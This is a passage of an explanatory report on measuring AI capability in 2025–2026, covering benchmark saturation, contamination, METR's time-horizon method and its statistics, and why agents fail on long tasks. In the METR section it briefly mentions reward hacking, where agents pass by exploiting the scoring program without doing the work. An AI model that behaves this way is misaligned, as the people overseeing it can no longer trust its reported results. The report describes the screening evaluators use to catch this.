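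Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions in subjects from chemistry to law, stayed difficult for longer. When it appeared in early 2025, the best model, o3-mini, scored 13.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 had the leading score in April 2026, at 44.7%, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

The best score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro was 53% at the end of 2025. Todd's forecast for a year later had been 23%, well above the average expert forecast. MirrorCode is more demanding because models must rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

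Which model is strongest depends on the subject. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale, GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 overall and 170 in mathematics. But it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Images

Models have also improved quickly on images, but from a lower base. In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott wrote that models handled simple natural images, such as ordinary photographs, easily but had more trouble with schematics and screenshots. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, both below the human average. The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.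 All these models are now more than a year old, so the scores mainly show how quickly vision was improving.

Models improved even faster at reading a screen well enough to use a computer. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over 2025. OpenAI also reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but that was on OSWorld 2.0, a different test, so the matching figures don't mean that progress stopped.

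Image generation is harder to score because most requests have many acceptable results. A grader can count the cups on a table or check the spelling on a sign, but whether the picture suits its purpose is a matter of taste. The image generators of 2022 often drew hands with too many fingers and signs full of nonsense letters. By 2025 the leading models usually got both right but still made mistakes with exact counts, crowded scenes and small text.

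### What these tasks have in common

Most of these tasks are verifiable. They are also well defined and self-contained, as Lee points out about AI tests in general. At work, a task often depends on other tasks and other people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted that reinforcement learning would make models "narrowly superhuman" at abstract problems whose answers are easy to verify. Results in mathematics since then fit this prediction well.

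The best evidence that checking matters comes from comparing parts of the same task. A program can check whether a proof is valid, for example, but not easily whether a reader can follow it. In First Proof's October test, experts graded each solution for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. A third of the responses from ProofCouncil, the top system, received negative average scores for their writing.

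In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, tried to read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to optimisation problems. She had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. The proof had a Lean certificate, but she found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

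Training data also seem to matter. Models did worse on questions about schematics than on questions about photographs, even though both can be equally complete and easy to mark. A plausible reason is that photographs are far more common on the web. In mathematics, models have a vast literature to learn from, even when nobody has solved the problem. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

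### Could the questions have leaked?

A model that saw a question and its answer during training, a problem researchers call contamination, may repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes the rise in reasoning scores partly to better models and partly to test sets that probably ended up in the training data. Old public tests are the most likely to be contaminated. Only twelve of FrontierMath's problems are public, but OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the others, so contamination can't be completely ruled out there either.

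OpenAI has also mistaken retrieved results for new discoveries. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of the company, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several open Erdős problems, but it had found them in papers that were already published. eWeek describes the backlash to the post, which Weil deleted.

Newly written tests address most of this objection. First Proof ran its systems from 2 to 5 October 2026 and published the human solutions on 14 October, too late for any of those systems to have trained on them. Open problems address it even better, because there is no existing proof to leak. Contamination may still inflate a particular score by an unknown amount, but it can't explain the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

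A weaker version of the objection is that models only recombine what they have read. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in ways that can count as real research, and say it can be hard to place a given proof on it. OpenAI's October results seem to vary. One paper proved a major partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, but Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code". Human mathematicians also build on known methods, so recombination doesn't by itself make a result less impressive.

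### When a score stops being informative

Lee traces how MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, became saturated. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without reproducing those errors. Since 2024, frontier models had all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be noise. Companies eventually stopped reporting MMLU scores.

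The hardest tier of FrontierMath is now in a similar position. It has 41 private problems, and the 97.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra corresponds to 40 of them. Even a much better model could beat Astra by only one problem. Errors in the benchmark also complicate comparisons over time. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. These corrections may explain some of the rise in scores since 2025, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

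A score near the maximum shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, but not how much harder the tasks could get before the model failed, or whether the next model is any better. It also reveals little about work the test left out.

New tests do appear, but Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* warns that they are less and less likely to last more than a year. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* recommends giving up at least one feature of the older tests: text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks, or human experts who can beat the models. Each choice has a drawback. Open problems have no human score for comparison, and First Proof needed thirty experts for two days to grade ten problems. Longer tasks such as MirrorCode's can still be graded automatically, but a single attempt may run for weeks.

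## How long a task can a model finish?

In November 2026, the best public models had about an even chance of finishing a software task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Both figures are time horizons measured by METR, and the newer one comes from Kinniment and colleagues. To avoid the problem of saturated tests, METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, then finds the length at which a model fails half the time.

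There is good evidence that time horizons are growing quickly. The evidence for any particular number of hours is much weaker, especially for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them and has mostly had to estimate how long those tasks take people.

### Timing people and running agents

The best-documented version of the test is METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026. Its 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people from one second to more than 20 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result as a pass or a fail.

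METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

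About four people attempt a typical task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at UC Berkeley. METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, as METR acknowledges. The people who would have needed the longest are presumably the most likely to give up.

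To test a model, METR then chooses a scaffold for it and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks, before running the agent about six times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### The success curve

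For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times t must double to reach h. When t equals h, the difference is zero and p is one half.

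Take an invented model with h = 10 hours and β = 0.6. At the 80% horizon the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and ten hours halved 2.3 times is about 2 hours. The same curve gives these predictions for other lengths:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
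| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the steepness, β. With the 50% horizon fixed at 10 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 4.5 hours if β were 1.2, but only 24 minutes if β were 0.3.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. In the example, the 99% horizon is 3 minutes, so measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

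METR also stops large groups of similar tasks from dominating the curve. Its tasks belong to about 80 families, and it weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times as much. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time.

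### From one hour to 27

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged the original suite of 170 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR also removed or repaired tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. These changes moved some estimates considerably:

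| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
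| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, so growth looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 show how uncertain its method had become for the strongest models. In February 2026, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. It then found that its curve fitting mistakenly included an unnecessary penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). When METR corrected the mistake in March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

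The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the exact figure literally but still found the result impressive. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

By then, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged suite had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. It had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on where a strong model's success rate would fall to half. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

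The November update dealt with this by adding harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested. Newsroom America reports that the update also included more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse.

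The model is as likely to fail as to succeed on a task that takes an expert 27 hours, or about three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal (2026) overstated this result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which reported that models could complete tasks that take an expert about a full working week.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. When METR first tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes in March 2026, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio held for the newest models, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of a little over two and a half hours. With the steeper curve that METR gets when it fits a single slope to all models, the figure would be about five hours. These rough calculations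 suggest that tasks the newest models can finish four times out of five involve hours of work rather than days.

Even the 27-hour figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, which is slower than doubling every 3.6 months. A likely explanation is that the new tasks are harder for their length, so a model gets a shorter horizon on them than it would have on the old suite.

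This also makes forecasts hard to judge. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she decided this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours for the sorts of tasks then in METR's suite. The November figure is much closer to her January forecast, but the tasks had changed, so it doesn't show that she was wrong to revise it.

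The November figure also may not cover the most capable models in existence, since it describes public ones. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic, so the size of the step in hours is unclear.

### What a time horizon does not mean

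A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for 27 hours. METR says agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all 27-hour jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most real work. METR rates each task on sixteen factors that make work messy, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average task scores 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. Agents' scores also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.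 Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are more than 30 times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work.

The comparison is with a skilled person who is new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as something a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time, because much of an unfamiliar job is finding out how things work. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

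A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still solve some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It solved about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

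Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts at a task were independent, METR's curve would predict that a model's attempts all succeed or all fail on about 60% of tasks. The observed figure was 83%. Running an agent repeatedly is therefore less likely to make it reliable, because a task it fails once is often one it will always fail. But the result also suggests that an agent could be very dependable on the right set of tasks. Those tasks are hard to identify, and task length evidently isn't enough to do it.

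### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's time horizon relies on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for models, whether the time goes from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the data determine the relationship. In one version of their analysis, the chance of success follows

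log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for a model. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It came out close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, how long a task takes a person says very little about how hard it is for a model.

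A tenfold increase in time horizon therefore doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line, though most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new estimates for some of these models, mainly from the GPT-4 era, fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

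This criticism hardly affects the strongest models Nguyen and Fithian examined, for which the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide. It matters more for future models, because there is no particular reason for the relationship to stay straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattened again, horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with α, their direct estimate of each model's ability. After rescaling, METR's horizons were almost identical to α, and closer to it than to the horizons from the flexible curve. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of how much models have improved at software tasks, even where the hours on its vertical axis are misleading.

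Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a much poorer guide to whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little correlation with success on video-understanding tasks, and another study that found it a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even where the method works, its results depend on the test. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied it to unusual machine-learning problems and got a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to an online collection of mathematical programming problems and concluded that a horizon summarizes performance on one benchmark rather than being a constant of the model.

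### The longest tasks

METR's data is weakest on long tasks, which matter most for current models. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

According to METR's note on modelling assumptions, about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily take a person 5 hours or 50.

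These errors probably make the tasks that appear longest look longer than they are, because the most extreme values in any set of noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would reduce the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The 80% horizons would probably rise by about 20%.

The shape of the curve also means that better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but models occasionally do. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable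 curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

A few tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' 50% horizons changed by no more than about 10%. Almost all of the effect came from RE-Bench, a group of five research engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, which could have explained the drop, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the result is mostly noise from a small set of tasks.

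METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical choices. Its published intervals already allow for that uncertainty, which is partly why they are so wide. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that they are too wide to distinguish models that obviously differ. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable.

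Timing more people on more long tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the long tasks in the November update are also estimates, so the 27-hour figure probably has much the same weakness as the earlier figures.

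### Why the trend is more reliable than the hours

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the end of November, tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters. It allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks with no successful attempt. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

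The horizons themselves changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's correction for noise lowers the strongest models' horizons, whereas ErnestScribbler's correction for failures raises them, so it isn't clear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

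An error that changes all the task times by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. If people needed only half as long as METR estimates, the horizon would have grown from 30 minutes to 13.5 hours instead of from one hour to 27, which is the same number of doublings. Even an error that affected only the newest models, and cut the 27 hours by a third, would remove only a little more than half a doubling out of nearly five since March 2025.

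ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because that would require data from METR on who attempted which tasks. If it did, this bias would make those tasks look too short relative to the others. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and horizons would have grown faster.

The choice of tasks affects the trend more than the measurements of how long people take. Switching to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. Different tests still give broadly similar rates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, despite its much longer horizons.

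Rapid growth has also lasted longer than some people expected. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of spending on computing power. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so there was no sign of the slowdown by November. But the faster pace may be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

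Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. Without such a scale, an exponential rise in hours doesn't establish an exponential rise in ability. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of this problem.

Cotra suspects that most projects of many person-months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is much easier to split up. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Their time horizon would then become practically unlimited, even if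 no single agent became more capable.

She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring the calendar time a large human team would need, instead of the time one person would need alone. By that measure, a project that a team could split up and finish in a week is a one-week task, even if it would take one person many months.

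## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. This effect, called compounding error, would lower success even if every step stayed equally easy. Experiments have also found trajectory-induced degradation, in which an agent's earlier work makes its later steps harder. The evidence for this degradation is strongest where agents build on code they have damaged. It is still unclear how much of the overall fall in success it explains on realistic tasks.

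### More steps, more chances to fail

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
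| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it raises the length of task an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 138. Time horizons can keep growing exponentially even as gains in per-step accuracy shrink.

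The formula makes strong assumptions. Real steps differ in difficulty, agents fix some of their mistakes, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

### The half-life model

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this rate of failure a hazard. A constant hazard produces the same exponential decline as radioactive decay, so each agent has a half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon h:

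p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task, measured by how long it takes a human, squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, because three stretches, each with an 80% chance of success, give a 51% chance overall. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

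The measured ratios are lower. METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The ratio was 0.18 for GPT-5 and about 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's choice of curve explains only part of this gap, because Opus 4.6's ratio would still be only a little over 0.2 without its failures on very short tasks.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data had convinced him that a Weibull curve was better:

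p = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the overall failure rate, and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, this is the half-life model, and if k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the figures for recent models. Compared with the half-life model, this curve predicts more success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones.

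The length of task that models can complete with high reliability is very hard to estimate, because curves that fit the data about equally well give very different results. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling hazard inferred from success rates on tasks of different lengths doesn't establish that an agent which has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

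Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The combined hazard falls over time even though the hazard within each task is constant, because the hard tasks cause most of the early failures and the successes on longer tasks come mainly from the easy kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. A similar mixture could explain the human result, since the human data combine people of different ability.

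If success follows METR's logistic curve, a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards could fully account for any ratio of a quarter or less. Of the 20 models Zhao analysed on METR's newer set of tasks, 19 have ratios in this range. The low ratios are therefore consistent with a constant hazard within each task, but they rule out a single half-life for all tasks.

Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations, because an agent tends to fail a difficult task every time. Nguyen and Fithian found this consistency in METR's data. Zhao used it to estimate the hazard within tasks and found no evidence that the hazard falls, and signs that it rises for some of the strongest models. But this estimate assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments, described below, give reason to doubt that.

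*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes that agents fail more often on long tasks because those tasks tend to be harder, not because they have more steps that can go wrong. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, and an attempt as a match between the agent and the task. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than the half-life model does.

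### Expected and observed success

A better way to look for an effect of length is to measure an agent's success on each stage of a task separately, use those rates to predict its success on the whole task, and compare the prediction with the measured result. Peng and colleagues propose this in their July 2026 paper and give the example of an agent that must make four independent repairs to a program. If it succeeds at each repair 80% of the time when starting fresh, then with compounding error alone it should complete all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. A measured success rate of about 41% would give no reason to look for another cause.

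Now suppose the agent completes all four only 10% of the time. Peng and colleagues measure the shortfall with what they call the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(expected success / observed success) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

The residual is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A residual of 1.41 nats means that the agent succeeded about a quarter as often as expected. Zero means that the prediction was right, and a negative residual means that the agent did better than expected, perhaps because feedback from one stage helped with the next.

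The residual can also be divided among the stages. If the four repairs in the example contributed 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 nats, the investigation would start with the third, which has the largest share, although the damage might have happened during the first repair and shown up only later.

A large residual doesn't show what caused it. Earlier edits might have broken the program, the growing transcript might have distracted the model, or the agent might have lost track of the goal. The residual also depends on how the tester sets up the separate stages. Starting the agent at stage three may show it which file to look at, which it would have to find for itself in a full run. Testing the stages separately may also give the agent more total time and computing power. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that two reasonable set-ups could give residuals of opposite sign, in which case there would be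 no firm conclusion.

Estimating residuals reliably also takes many runs. With 100 trials of each repair and 100 of the whole task, the margin of error in this example would be about ±0.6 nats, so the true shortfall could be anywhere from about twofold to more than sevenfold. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only ten successes on the whole task. Grading errors could make the result even less reliable. Peng and colleagues cite an audit of software tests in which reviewers disagreed with the automatic grade in 1.4% of cases for one kind of test and 32.4% for another.

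### Earlier mistakes in the conversation

Sinha and colleagues looked for a cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed, using a task so simple that it needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first fifteen turns right. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, which wouldn't happen if errors were simply accumulating at a constant rate.

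Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the conversation alone reduced accuracy. Adding wrong answers to the history reduced it further. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely continuations of text, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

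Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. But reasoning removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

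This is good evidence of a cause, but only on an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. That estimate is much weaker evidence, because an agent can repeat a mistake for many other reasons, such as not knowing what else to try.

### The same steps in a longer task

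Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. Zhao gave two small open reasoning models a calculation in which each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Some versions were twice as long as others but began with the same steps.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48, a fall of 15.5 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 32 points when the task was longer. Neither rate would have fallen if the start of a long task were as easy for the models as a short task.

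The longer lists of numbers in the prompt contributed most to the higher error rate in both models, even though they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to Qwen3-8B's input. Zhao couldn't tell whether the model had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or with the longer reasoning it produced. When Qwen3-8B started the second half as a new task from the correct midpoint, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

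These models are much less capable than frontier models, and the task involved no tools. But the experiment shows that the opening of a long task can be harder than a short task with the same content. If the same is true of METR's tasks, part of what looks like risk building up over a task is difficulty that was there from the start.

### Earlier mistakes in the work itself

When an agent changes files, its later steps depend on those files as well as on the conversation. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChainSWE* with 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects. They arranged the bugs in 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, and the fixes in each chain touch overlapping parts of the code.

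In one condition, the agent started every bug from code in which the project's own developers had correctly fixed the earlier ones. In another, it started from the code it had produced itself. Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the correct code and 36.5% from their own. The difference grew along the chain:

| Model and starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
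|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct code | 61% | 70% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5, its own code | 63% | 41% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correct code | 60% | 68% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own code | 60% | 38% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correct code | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its own code | 45% | 25% | 15% |

When agents started from correct code, they fixed later bugs more often than first bugs, so the later bugs weren't harder in themselves. Jin and colleagues also found that in 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%), the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code.

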